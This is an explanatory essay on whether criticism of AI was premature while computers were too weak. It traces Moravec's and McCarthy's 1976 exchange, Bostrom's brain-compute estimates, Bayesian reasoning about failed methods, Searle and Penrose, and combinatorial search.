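# Is criticism of AI premature until computers are powerful enough for human-level intelligence?

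## The claim and the 1976 dispute between Moravec and McCarthy

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make machines, mostly computer programs, that act intelligently. From the 1950s on, critics pointed to the many things these programs could not do. Some defenders of the field answered that computers were far too weak for those failures to mean much, so scepticism was premature until machines had roughly the power that human-level intelligence needs. Other researchers, just as hopeful about AI, disagreed. They thought the field did not understand how to program intelligence, and that faster machines would not supply that understanding.

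Two people at Stanford University wrote down these positions in May 1976, about two and a half weeks apart. Hans Moravec, a young researcher in computer vision, wrote an essay in favour of raw computing power. John McCarthy, a founder of AI and the supervisor of Moravec's 1980 doctoral thesis, wrote a page of comments doubting it.

### Some terms

*Compute* is the amount of calculation a machine can do, or has done, regardless of which program it runs. The usual measure of speed is MIPS (millions of instructions per second) for older computers and FLOP/s for newer ones. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these a machine does each second.

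A better *algorithm*, or step-by-step procedure for getting a result, can substitute for a faster computer. Suppose a program has to find a name in an alphabetical list of a million names. If it reads from the top, it may need a million steps. If it looks in the middle, discards the half that cannot contain the name and repeats, it needs at most about twenty. The second method can therefore speed up the search as much as a computer 50,000 times as fast would. Much of the disagreement between Moravec and McCarthy was about whether intelligence has shortcuts of this kind.

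In 1976 people wrote most AI programs by hand. Today's leading systems get most of their abilities from *training*, in which an algorithm gradually adjusts a very large set of numbers in the system to improve its performance on examples or tasks. *Training compute* is the total calculation used to produce a system, excluding the calculation used to run it afterwards. The 1976 dispute was about how fast a machine could run a program, and training compute became part of the argument much later.

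*Human-level AGI* (artificial general intelligence) is a machine that can do about the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. McCarthy (2007), in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, described the field's ultimate aim in similar terms and defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The *compute threshold* of a method for building such a machine is the least compute with which that method would reach human level. The threshold differs between methods and nobody knows it in advance, so "powerful enough for human-level intelligence" does not specify a single, known amount of compute.

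### The claim and its ancestry

The *hardware argument* is the claim that AI's failures on machines too weak for the task are no evidence against AI. "Premature" is a summary of this argument, not a quotation, though the philosopher Nick Bostrom came close to it. His *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) has a section headed "Why the past failure of AI is no argument against its future success". Bostrom estimated that human-like performance needs at least about 10^14 operations per second, and that the machines available to AI researchers during the stagnation of the 1970s and 1980s managed about 10^6. On those figures they were too slow by a factor of a hundred million, and the project "couldn't possibly have succeeded at that stage". On this view, the stagnation showed that AI was harder than the pioneers had thought, but not that it would stay out of reach for good.

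The last of those conclusions holds up even if Bostrom's numbers are badly off. "Couldn't possibly" is a much stronger claim. It is true only if every method, including those nobody had thought of, requires more computing power than a 1980 computer had, but Bostrom got his figures by estimating how much computation the brain does.

The opposing position, the *insight view*, is that missing ideas about how to program intelligence limit progress more than machine speed does. McCarthy had held this view since before AI was a field. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) allowed that the computers of the time might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but said the main obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have".

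*Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, by the mathematician Alan Turing (1950), contains support for both sides. In line with the hardware argument, Turing suspected that people who said a machine could never do certain things were generalising from the machines they had seen, and that many of the limits they noticed came from very small storage. But he also called the problem "mainly one of programming" and thought it probably unnecessary to make machines any faster. He estimated that about sixty people working at his own rate of a thousand digits of program a day might finish the job in fifty years, if they threw nothing away.

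### Moravec's case for raw power

Moravec (1976) opened *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* by arguing that octopuses, birds and mammals evolved clever behaviour largely independently. One of his examples is an octopus that pulls the cork from a sunken fishbowl to get at the lobster inside. He reasoned that if evolution could produce such behaviour several times by trial and error, with limited time and materials, engineers should be able to produce it too.

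The standard computer in AI laboratories was the PDP-10, made by Digital Equipment Corporation. Moravec estimated, first from the human visual system and then from the number of neurons in the brain, that it had about a millionth of the power needed for human-level intelligence. He called this gap a "major distorting influence" on the field and a reason for its disappointing progress.

By "distorting," Moravec meant that slow machines affected which methods researchers tried, as well as how fast their programs ran. A researcher whose machine is a million times too slow cannot try the obvious way of solving a problem if it takes a lot of computation, and so has to look for a way that takes little, even where nothing suggests that one exists. Talented people spend years on that search. When it fails, they seem to have discovered something about intelligence, although they may only have run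 into the limits of a PDP-10.

Moravec illustrated the point with flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it. Flight was "heartbreakingly difficult" without enough power for the weight, as Samuel Langley's steam-powered aircraft had shown, but with enough power "anything will fly", even a shingle. Engineers could best refine their understanding of lift and turbulence once they had bad aeroplanes to learn from. Moravec expected AI to develop in the same way. Researchers with powerful machines would run clumsy schemes against one another, learn from the outcomes and use the improved programs to help write better ones.

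Moravec expected that a million dollars would buy human-equivalent hardware in about ten years. The price of electronics had fallen tenfold every five years, and he thought it would fall faster for a while. The date he predicted turned out to be much too early.

According to Moravec, early AI researchers knew that their machines might be much too small, but hoped that clever mathematics and better electronics would soon make up the difference. Computers did get ten times better every five years, but the results were still "embarrassingly sparse". Researchers then stopped mentioning the problem, partly from wishful thinking and partly because it might make AI look impractical and cost them their funding. Moravec also blamed "scientific snobbery", because influential people wanted AI to resemble theoretical physics, where finding the laws comes first and building things is easy afterwards.

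This last part is the weakest in the essay. It explains why people might have ignored a true claim, but gives no reason to think the claim is true. Some of these people had also thought about the matter and disagreed.

Moravec wrote a second version that July and revised it in 1978. It describes more fully the results that needed explaining. Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, listed programs that occasionally beat champions at checkers, did symbolic algebra better than most people trained in it, and understood spoken commands from vocabularies of a hundred words. A vision program could decide whether there was a screw at the end of a shaft. The most disappointing results were in seeing, hearing and common sense, which people find effortless. He thought this was to be expected if machines were weakest, relative to people, at whatever the human nervous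 system has special wiring for. He also noted that the largest scientific computers ran about a hundred times as fast as the laboratories' PDP-10 and sold for around ten million dollars, so part of the shortage of computing power was due to a lack of money.

### McCarthy's reply

McCarthy (1976), in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, doubted the essay's conclusions. He saw no guarantee that the AI ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power then available, a thousand times what Moravec was asking for. He also thought that the computers of the time could reach human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if "well enough programmed".

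McCarthy claimed both that more computing power would not be sufficient, given what people then knew, and that it was not necessary, given what they might come to know. A reader can accept the first claim without believing that a PDP-10 could ever have thought like a person. McCarthy offered no argument in the comments for the second, bolder claim, and it is hard to see what could have refuted it at the time, since failing to write a program doesn't prove that it can't be written. The "perhaps" before vision suggests that McCarthy was less sure that cleverness could replace speed in Moravec's own subject.

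McCarthy then conceded that the shortest path to AI "may well include the million-fold increase in processing power" that Moravec proposed. The two men therefore largely agreed that laboratories should want faster computers, but they disagreed about the reasons for the failures so far. Moravec mostly blamed the machines, while McCarthy blamed the ideas, so in his view it was not too soon to criticise those ideas in 1976.

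McCarthy's sharpest remark was that Moravec's claim of "known brute force solutions to most AI problems", methods that would work on a powerful enough computer, was "simply false". The flight analogy depends on that claim. Enough thrust will lift a shingle because air pushes on any object that moves through it, so someone trying to build an aircraft already has a method that works badly. AI has an equivalent for chess, since a program can in principle examine every line of play. But nobody in 1976 could have said what a program for common-sense reasoning should search through or how it would recognise a good answer. McCarthy seems to have been right to dispute the word "most". He thought the claim could be tested for vision, because a patient researcher could run the supposed brute-force method slowly on an existing machine.

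McCarthy also objected to the biology. Moravec had taken the spread of nervous systems through the animal kingdom as a sign of their advantages. McCarthy replied that evolution cannot reach every design that an engineer can, though he allowed that he might have misread the passage. If there are good designs that evolution could never have found, the brain's compute shows that one design works at that scale, but it is little evidence of the minimum compute needed.

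### Later statements of the two positions

Neither man changed his position much. Asked in 2007 whether computers were fast enough to be intelligent, McCarthy answered that in his opinion those "of 30 years ago were fast enough", if only people knew how to program them. He was referring to machines from about 1977, much the same ones that Moravec had found a million times too slow. He noted that some people thought much faster computers were necessary as well as new ideas.

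McCarthy stated a stricter principle in the same text. Whenever computers need a lot of computation to do as well as people, he wrote, this shows that the program's designers do not understand the mechanisms that would do the task efficiently. He applied this to chess programs, which by then played at grandmaster level. The principle is reasonable as a claim about understanding but much too convenient as an account of what holds AI back, because it treats any success achieved with a lot of computation as further evidence of missing ideas. For anyone who wants to know when machines will be able to do something, and does not mind how they do it, the chess programs are evidence in Moravec's favour.

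Moravec restated his view in a 1998 paper, arguing that AI improves at the rate researchers get faster hardware. Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, objected that Moravec's examples, among them chess and speech recognition, came from fields that many AI researchers had long avoided because they looked limited by processor speed. Those researchers had chosen problems that seemed limited by how much the program knew, so it was unclear why faster machines would help there.

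In his reply, Moravec mostly blamed money for AI's lack of powerful computers, but he gave as a minor reason that "McCarthy and others didn't believe it was necessary" and had taught generations of students the same. He called it a "giant mistake" to try for full intelligence by imitating only the conscious surface of thought. He said most human cleverness is unconscious and needs trillions of operations per second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. When Hanson pressed him, Moravec agreed that other bottlenecks would appear if someone gave a few researchers enormous computing power overnight. His claim that computer power was "the pacing factor" under current circumstances is more modest than the slogan about flying and easier to defend.

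Samuel Albanie, who evaluates AI models, took up the 1976 essay's argument at the end of 2025. *Reflections on 2025* (Albanie, 2025) treats the essay as the founding text of what he calls the "Compute Theory of Everything". He had earlier designed computer vision systems at Oxford, where he spent months building his own assumptions about images into them. In early 2021 he was shocked when a simpler system that used far more training compute overtook his approach. One researcher's change of mind is weak evidence for such a broad theory, but it did happen in computer vision, the field where Moravec had felt the shortage of computing power himself and McCarthy had hedged.

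Albanie's version also leaves less room for new ideas than Moravec's, which described the remaining problems as ones of "scale and complexity" that would yield to incremental improvements and "occasional insights into sub-problems". Within ten days, a blogger who quoted Albanie at length repeated the old reply in *The compute theory of everything* (2026). The blogger agreed that enough compute is necessary but denied that it is sufficient, arguing that the design of current language models is too limited for more compute to solve all their problems.

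### Four things people call criticism of AI

Whether criticism is premature depends on what the critic is claiming, and at least four quite different claims go by that name.

One criticism is that machine intelligence is impossible in principle. According to McCarthy, the philosopher John Searle holds that the very idea of an intelligent non-biological machine is incoherent. This argument does not depend on how well any program performs, so weak hardware is no reason to postpone judging it. But McCarthy also mentions people who reason that AI must be impossible because it has not reached human level by now. They rely entirely on AI's track record, which cannot support that conclusion if the computers were too weak.

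A critic may instead say that a particular method cannot work. Whether that criticism is premature depends on what is wrong with the method. MYCIN, a 1974 program, diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood and, within its limits, did better than medical students or practising doctors. By McCarthy's account it had concepts for bacteria, symptoms and treatments, but none for patients, hospitals, death or events in time. A faster computer would have run the same rules sooner without adding the missing concepts, so critics did not need to wait for one to point out the problem. Other methods fail because they can examine too few possibilities or learn from too few examples. Dismissing such a method after a trial on a small machine might well have been premature, since it could have had far less computing power than it needed.

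The complaint that progress is slow differs from the others because it is partly a report of fact. The mathematician James Lighthill made it in a 1973 survey for the British Science Research Council, and Moravec made it himself three years later. Better computers in the future cannot change whether such a report was true when it was made. The hardware argument is a reason to postpone only the forecast that often accompanies the report, that progress will stay slow. Moravec expected progress to speed up as machines improved. McCarthy gave no date, and wrote in 2007 that most AI researchers thought new fundamental ideas were needed, so the arrival of human-level AI could not be predicted.

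Finally, some critics say that AI does harm. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum saw no limit in principle to how intelligent a computer could become, but he still thought people should not hand some things over to one. The hardware argument does not apply to this objection, which becomes more pressing if the machines do become powerful enough.

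## What failure on a weak machine can show

Bostrom's case about AI's past failures takes up only a few paragraphs of his 1998 paper. In steps, it runs roughly like this:

1. The computers that AI researchers had in the 1970s and 1980s were about a hundred million times too slow for human-level performance.
2. On a machine that far short, every program fails to reach human level, whether or not the ideas behind it are sound.
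3. So the failures of those decades are no evidence that the ideas were unsound, or that AI will fail in future.

The conclusion follows from the premises. If a car won't start because its tank is empty, the owner can't learn from that whether the spark plugs work.

Bostrom went on to argue that, with human-equivalent hardware in sight, "the cause of AI's past failure will then no longer be present". This assumes that weak hardware was the only cause. Weak hardware may have been enough to cause the failure, but missing ideas may have been enough too, in which case better hardware alone would not bring success. Bostrom argued separately that engineers could get the ideas by copying the brain's learning rules and starting structure, and his "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would know enough in fifteen years. His optimism depends on that argument as much as on the one about hardware.

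Bostrom also had to explain why AI had made so little progress, since a weak machine might still allow partial success. He quoted Moravec, who held that AI's budgets had shrunk as fast as computers got cheaper. Researchers had about 1 MIPS throughout, from the ten-million-dollar machines of the mid-1960s to the ten-thousand-dollar workstations of the late 1980s. Bostrom added that the computers of the 1970s had roughly the power of insects and achieved roughly insect-level intelligence.

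That last comparison is very loose. If it held up, it would be evidence for the hardware argument, because the machines would have done about as well as expected from their computing power. The physicist Roger Penrose, reviewing Moravec's book *Mind Children* in *The New York Review of Books* (1990), objected to a similar comparison between robots and spiders. Computers do calculations no spider could do, but Penrose said he would like to see a spider-sized robot spin a web.

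### How much one failure counts

The second premise is too strong because nobody knows the compute threshold of an untried method. After a program fails, a researcher can only estimate how likely it is that the machine was powerful enough. The researcher can then use that estimate in Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, to work out how much the failure should change their beliefs. The rule compares how likely the evidence is if a hypothesis is true with how likely it is if the hypothesis is false.

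Let H be the hypothesis that a particular method reaches human level given enough compute. Suppose the researcher starts out undecided, at 50%. Let *a* be the chance that the machine was adequate, supposing that H is true. Bugs and bad luck can sink a good method even on an adequate machine, so suppose that it succeeds there 80% of the time. If H is false, the method always fails. If H is true, it fails with probability 1 − 0.8*a*. After one failure, the researcher's belief in H should be

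(1 − 0.8*a*) / (2 − 0.8*a*).

The inputs are invented, but they show how the inference behaves:

| Chance that the machine was adequate | Belief in H after one failure | Lowest possible belief after repeated failures on that machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49.8% | 49.7% |
| 50% | 37.5% | 33.3% |
| 90% | 21.9% | 9.1% |

If the chance that the machine was good enough is 1%, the hardware argument is almost right, and the failure should change hardly anyone's mind. If the chance is 90%, a critic has good grounds for doubting the method, although a remaining belief of about 22% that it works is too high to call the method refuted. How premature it is to criticize a method for failing therefore depends on how likely it is that the machine was good enough. Much of the quarrel between Moravec and McCarthy was about that probability.

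The last column assumes that separate attempts on an adequate machine succeed or fail independently. Even then, a thousand failures on a machine that was almost certainly too weak add very little to the first, because the machine's lack of power would explain them all, so a long record of failure can be much weaker evidence than it seems.

Failure should also change what an optimist believes about the threshold. In the middle row, the researcher initially gave 25% to "the method works and this machine is adequate" and 25% to "the method works but needs more compute". After the failure, those figures are about 6% and 31%. An optimist who responds that the method must need a bigger machine is therefore right up to a point, though this may sound like an excuse. They should also have become less confident in the method overall.

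All of this concerns one method. Its failure is weaker evidence against the claim that *some* method will produce human-level AI, since a person can give up on one method and still hope another will work.

### The same failure does not help the optimist

A failure that is almost no evidence against AI is also no evidence for it. Someone who gave H a probability of 5% before a failure on a machine with a 1% chance of being adequate should still give it just under 5% afterwards. The hardware argument means this person can't cite the failure to support their doubts, but it gives them no reason to become more hopeful.

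People often miss this when they assume that faster computers will be intelligent. A forum post, *The weakest arguments for and against human level AI*, calls "Moore's Law hence AI!" the weakest argument on the optimistic side. (Moore's law is the trend by which computing power at a given price doubles every year or two.) According to the post, forecasters very rarely try to show why a computer with the memory or speed of a brain should suddenly become intelligent. Moravec at least mentioned software, but he only assumed that it would keep pace with hardware.

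The best short reply, from one commenter, is that if hardware had stayed at 1970s levels, the most efficient programs for human-level AI that anyone could find might have been too demanding to run or even to experiment with. Better hardware removes that obstacle, so it should somewhat raise anyone's estimate of the chances of success. How much depends on other evidence that a workable method can be found, such as the existence of brains.

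People who argue that computers are still too weak for AI to be judged may also have to accept that it is too early to do much AI research. In a mailing-list message headed *Re: AI: Rodney A. Brooks online papers*, Hanson (2000) took seriously the possibility that hardware was the main limit on AI research. He reasoned that the best plan would then be to skip most of the research, invest the money and spend it once the machines were good enough.

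Moravec had already built a toy model of this trade-off in his 1998 exchange with Hanson. He imagined 1,000 researchers with ordinary workstations who would get adequate machines, and so achieve full AI, in year 20. Dismissing half of them and doubling everyone else's computing power would bring that forward to year 19. Keeping only ten, each with a supercomputer, would bring it forward to year 14, if ten people could make all the necessary discoveries. Moravec thought they couldn't. He wrote that much of the progress depended on luck, "and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". That is a good reason to keep employing researchers, but it also means that adequate hardware would not have been enough without many people's ideas.

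### Moving the threshold

A more serious worry is that nothing could refute the hardware argument. When a program fails, its defenders can say that the machine was too weak, and they can say the same if it fails again on a machine ten times as fast.

Bostrom estimated that human-level intelligence would require between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second. He expected the best supercomputers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. In a postscript of October 2005, he reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14, passing the lower figure on schedule, but that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. He wrote much the same in 2008.

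This doesn't refute Bostrom. The lower figure was an optimistic bound that assumed programmers could imitate groups of a thousand neurons very efficiently. He had also allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get such machines. But together, these allowances put about thirty years between the earliest and latest dates when the hardware might be adequate. The 2005 postscript also mentioned a much more detailed brain simulation that would need about 2 × 10^19 operations per second, two hundred times his original upper figure. Bostrom did not use it to excuse the lack of a breakthrough, but someone else easily could.

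The remedy is to assign probabilities to the possible thresholds before seeing the results. Suppose a defender gives H 50% and says that, if H is true, the threshold is equally likely to lie in each of the next five tenfold increases in compute. Suppose also that, as before, a good method has an 80% chance of having succeeded once researchers have passed its threshold. If the method keeps failing, the defender's belief in H should fall from 50% to 46% after the first tenfold increase, then to 40%, 34%, 26% and 17% after the next four. The later failures lower it more than the first does. A defender who then adds another five tenfold increases is relying on possibilities they had previously given no chance.

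Such a commitment means something only if the defender names the method, the performance that would count as success, and how long researchers get with the machine. "AI will work when computers are powerful enough" specifies none of these. Similarly, someone who holds the insight view and explains every failure by a missing idea should say which failures, on which machines, would have been surprising if the ideas were already good enough.

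### Running the right program slowly

McCarthy made a more practical proposal, which was to test the brute-force solution to vision by running it slowly. A slow computer with enough memory gets the same answer as a fast one, only later, and one picture would have been enough for a demonstration.

Moravec's essay supplied the figures for this test. A PDP-10 took at least ten seconds to subtract the local average from every point in a 256 by 256 picture, a simple operation that brings out fine detail. On a picture of a million points, it would take 160 seconds. Moravec estimated that human vision does the equivalent of about a thousand such operations on each image, ten times a second. The PDP-10 was therefore, by his estimate, 1.6 million times too slow to match human vision.

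On the PDP-10, a thousand operations at 160 seconds each would take 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. In his comments on the essay, McCarthy pointed out that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. The newer KL-10 would take 32,000 seconds, a little under nine hours. McCarthy concluded that the brute-force solution of the vision problem "should be demonstrable". Moravec had allowed that a program could save a factor of about sixteen by not applying every operation to every part of the picture, and McCarthy thought the saving should be greater. A factor of sixteen would have reduced the PDP-10's time to less than three hours.

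A computer a million times too slow could still have processed a single image in about three days, which is a very good objection to the claim that the solutions were already *known*. Memory was a real difficulty. The PDP-10's whole main memory held about 9.4 million bits, and a million-point picture at eight bits a point would have filled most of it. Disks could have held the rest of the data but would have slowed the work further, so the memory limit explains a longer wait better than it explains the lack of any demonstration.

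A defender of Moravec can reply that nobody knew which thousand operations to run, and that finding out takes many attempts. At 44 hours an image, a computer can process about 200 images a year. If each new version of the program needs testing on a thousand images, each test takes about five years. A machine as fast as Moravec's estimate of human vision would finish the same test in under two minutes. The problem is worse for a program that has to learn, because a machine running a million times too slowly would need five million years to go through the experience of a child's first five years.

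Moravec made part of this case in 1976, when he wrote that AI needed "a stronger experimental base", as physics, aeronautics and meteorology did. He rejected slow simulation in one case, his proposed network of processors, because simulating it on an ordinary computer would permit only trivial trials, "and not many of these". He later assumed that engineers could reach AI by a feasible amount of trial and error, because evolution had produced intelligence with at most about 10^18 survival experiments, including failures.

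Hanson asked how many trials it would take, how that number would depend on the number of researchers, and what each trial would cost. Moravec's toy model didn't specify any of these, so "very many" could mean a thousand or a thousand billion.

The reply seems right to methodical experimenters in either camp. But if researchers need fast machines to find out which operations to run, they did not know the solution in 1976, as McCarthy said. A different version of the hardware argument still holds, in which compute matters largely because it helps people discover what to program.

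The slow-run test also suits some abilities better than others. A person can wait two days for a program to interpret a photograph, but a robot crossing a room can't wait that long to interpret what it sees. In *Ripples and Puddles* (2000), Moravec conceded that the claim "hardware is sufficient" can seem plausible for reasoning but called it "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data per second.

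### Searle and Penrose

Some critics would not change their minds even if computers became a billion times as fast. The philosopher John Searle took this position in *The New York Review of Books* in 1999, when he reviewed a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Searle granted, for the sake of argument, everything Kurzweil had predicted about computing power, but said that more power by itself brings a conscious machine "not one bit closer".

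His reason was the Chinese Room, a thought experiment he had first published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book. People pass in questions written in Chinese, and he follows the rules to write answers as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of them. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, whatever machine runs it. He added that a perfect computer simulation of digestion would not digest a pizza.

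Moravec (1999), in *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999*, replied that the man would need perhaps 50,000 years of rote work and billions of scratch notes to produce one second of intelligent conversation. He thought the understanding would lie in the changing pattern of symbols on all that paper, not in the man. The time required helps explain why the example misleads people, who picture someone leafing through a phrase book. But it doesn't settle the dispute, because Searle had already assumed that the program works, however long it takes.

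Searle's argument does not count against human-level AGI defined by the tasks a machine can do. His position here is also narrower than McCarthy's description of it. He saw no objection in principle to an artificial system, made of something other than neurons, that caused consciousness, but he denied that computation alone would cause it. Kurzweil protested in a letter to *The New York Review of Books* that Searle had attacked a caricature of his book, and even Searle reported in his review that Kurzweil admitted brute force is not enough by itself.

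Penrose's objection goes further than Searle's because it implies limits on what machines can do, whereas Searle accepted that a computer might in principle simulate the brain's behaviour. Penrose suspected that conscious thinking depends on physical processes that no computation can reproduce. Mathematicians know of precisely defined procedures that no computer can carry out, and the laws governing the brain might be of that kind. If so, Penrose wrote, computers will never achieve genuine understanding, insight or intelligence, however fast they become.

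People could examine that reasoning without waiting for fast computers, but fast computers are relevant to whether its conclusion is true. If machines come to do the things that supposedly require insight, Penrose's defenders must deny either that those things require insight or that the machines do them by computation alone. Penrose thought that Moravec's forecast "might not be an absurdly unreasonable one" for someone who accepts that thinking is computation. He disputed that assumption, which Moravec had hardly discussed.

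### Exponential search

Another criticism is about speed itself, but faster computers barely help to answer it. Suppose a program has to make *n* yes-or-no choices and can only find the right combination by trying all 2^*n* of them. Since 2^20 is about a million, a computer a million times as fast can handle only about twenty more choices in the same time. A program that could handle 40 choices can now handle 60, but 300 is still far out of reach. This *combinatorial explosion* was one of Lighthill's main complaints in 1973.

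In Searle's chess example, there are eight possible moves at each turn, so looking twelve turns ahead means examining about 69 billion positions. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second and would have needed just under six minutes. A machine a million times slower would get only a little over five turns ahead in that time. Nearly seven extra turns is a small gain from a millionfold increase in speed, but in chess it can separate a weak player from a very strong one.

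Commenters under *The weakest arguments for and against human level AI* disagreed about whether hardware could keep doubling until the search is feasible. One argued that a fixed problem takes the same amount of computation while computers improve, so enough doublings will always make it feasible. Another replied that the whole visible universe probably lacks the computing power for some brute-force schemes. The second commenter has the stronger argument. Going from 40 choices to 300 takes 260 doublings, or 390 years at one every eighteen months. Bostrom himself pointed out that physics rules out exponential growth for ever. Even a civilisation spreading through space could increase its computing power only about as fast as the cube of the time elapsed.

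A better algorithm is the more promising solution. The standard example of a search problem is 3-SAT, which starts with a list of conditions that can each be satisfied in three ways, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to decide whether any choice of true and false satisfies the whole list. Until October 2026, most researchers assumed that the time needed must grow exponentially with the number of variables, an assumption called the Exponential Time Hypothesis. As the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), an algorithm from the AI company OpenAI refuted it. With *n* variables, the exponent in the new running time grows slightly more slowly than *n*.

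That matters a great deal for theory but doesn't change the arithmetic above. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider (2026) calculated how large a problem must be before the new algorithm does anything cleverer than trying every combination. For the version with the best running time, the problem must have at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits, which is more than any computer could store.

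Practical programs avoid the explosion differently, by exploiting whatever structure a problem has. For instance, they may work out why one combination failed and then skip all the others that would fail for the same reason. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicted that the new algorithm would never beat the leading method of this type. He also wrote that, apart from codebreaking, people were running out of real-world problems that require a fast general method for every such search. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, which is still open.

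Moravec had described another way to avoid exponential growth in effort in 1976. The effort of designing something all at once grows exponentially with the number of parts, but a designer can build small assemblies first and then combine them. Sixty yes-or-no choices made together have about a billion billion combinations, while six groups of ten, each settled separately, have 6,144 in total, plus a little planning to fit the groups together. The result will usually be less efficient than the best possible design, and the method works only if the designer can tell whether each group is any good before seeing the whole.

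The exponential growth of search is a strong objection to methods that have to try every possibility. A critic could make this objection in 1976 without waiting for a faster machine, but it does not show that intelligence requires such methods.

### Evidence before the threshold

Researchers can usually tell whether a program improves with more compute, as well as whether it has reached human level. They can check for improvement even on machines far too weak for human-level intelligence.

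Suppose a method capable of reaching human level has a 90% chance of improving noticeably with each tenfold increase in compute, and a dead end, which may also improve for a while, has a 60% chance. Each improvement then multiplies the odds in favour of the method by 1.5. A researcher who starts at 50% would be about 77% confident in the method after three improvements in a row, but only 20% confident if the first increase brought no improvement. These numbers are invented too, and the calculation treats successive improvements as more independent than they are. But they show how testing a method at several levels of compute can produce evidence for either side even on a weak machine, whereas a single failure there would be almost no evidence.

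The strongest version of Moravec's case relies on evidence of this kind. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) tied AI's progress to the speed of researchers' machines. In a passage that Bostrom quoted, he wrote that personal computers went from 10 MIPS in 1993 to over 100 in 1997, and machines were "suddenly" reading text, recognising speech and driving across the country. Programs also changed over those years, so this sequence alone cannot show how much of the progress came from faster machines. Running one unchanged program at several speeds would be a cleaner test, and researchers could have done that in the 1970s.

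We may also learn little about one task from improvement on another. Moravec (1998) estimates in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* that matching the whole brain would take about 100 million MIPS. Chess machines reached champion level with about a thirtieth of that. Their steady improvement was good evidence that more compute would produce still better chess, but much weaker evidence about common sense, for which researchers in 1976 had no comparable program to speed up.

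## How much computing power human-level intelligence needs

The human brain is the only system that everyone agrees has human-level intelligence, so almost every estimate of the computing power required starts there. Researchers work out how fast a computer would have to be to do what the brain does, then ask when such computers will exist. Since 1976, their estimates of the required speed have ranged from about 10^12 operations per second to more than 10^20. Some estimates are in instructions, others in FLOPs or signals between neurons. These are different amounts of work, so the estimates can be compared only to within about a factor of ten.

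### Moravec's retina method

For the 1976 estimate, Moravec started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists had worked out how small groups of neurons there pick out edges, curves and movement. Each of these jobs is much like a simple operation that a vision program applies to every point of a picture, so Moravec could compare the two:

1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so each image that reaches the brain is like a picture of a million points.
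2. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that carries out one simple operation. If all of it computes as intensively as the retina, it applies about a thousand operations to each picture.
3. The eye handles about ten pictures a second, which makes 10,000 operations a second.
4. At 160 seconds each on a PDP-10, this gives the 1.6-million-fold shortfall that McCarthy's slow-run test started from.

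Moravec reduced this estimate to 100,000 PDP-10s for vision alone, because a program could skip some of the operations. He allowed a million PDP-10s for human-level intelligence. A PDP-10 carried out very roughly a million instructions per second, so this comes to about 10^12 instructions per second.

The second step is doubtful because Moravec had evidence about the retina but was guessing that the much less understood cortex does as much computing for its thickness. He also acknowledged how much his estimate depended on the way the program was written. The 100,000 machines would have to run efficient, hand-written machine code. Programs in interpreted Lisp, a more convenient language, would need 10 to 100 times as many machines.

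By 1998, Moravec had a better way to estimate the computing power needed to match nerve tissue, based on robot vision. The retina detects edges or motion at about a million places, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so matching the whole brain should take about 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

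The figure for the retina now rested on programs that people had run. Multiplying that figure by 100,000 still assumed that the rest of the brain does as much useful computing per cubic millimetre as the retina. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) called this step a "risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges".

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, which played chess about as well as Kasparov. Its chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of his estimate, and he found it plausible that a great player can apply about that fraction of the brain's power to chess. But nobody had measured the fraction, and he could have given the same explanation if Deep Blue had needed only a thousandth of his estimate.

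### Counting neurons and synapses

Anders Sandberg, who commented on the 1998 paper alongside Hanson, doubted that the retina was typical, because it is a flat, highly optimised structure that repeats the same circuits, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might compute much more. He also objected to scaling up by volume, since the brain has 10^11 to 10^12 neurons and the retina about 10^8, which makes the brain only 1,000 to 10,000 times as large by neuron count. Sandberg concluded that Moravec's estimate might be ten or a hundred times too small, but using this smaller multiplier would lower the estimate to between 10^12 and 10^13.

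Sandberg's own estimate was higher. He grouped the neurons of the cortex into about 10^8 columns, each connected to about 1% of the others, which gives 10^14 links. If each link carries 100 signals a second and each signal takes one instruction, the total is 10^16 instructions per second.

Moravec replied that volume is a better guide than neuron count, because evolution can as easily make two small neurons as one twice the size. He agreed that the retina was untypical but didn't know which way that would push the answer. Because vision is so important, evolution may have packed an unusual amount of computing into the retina, which would make his estimate too high. But the retina also has to be thin and transparent, and tissue without those constraints may do better. On counting signals, he thought that "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it".

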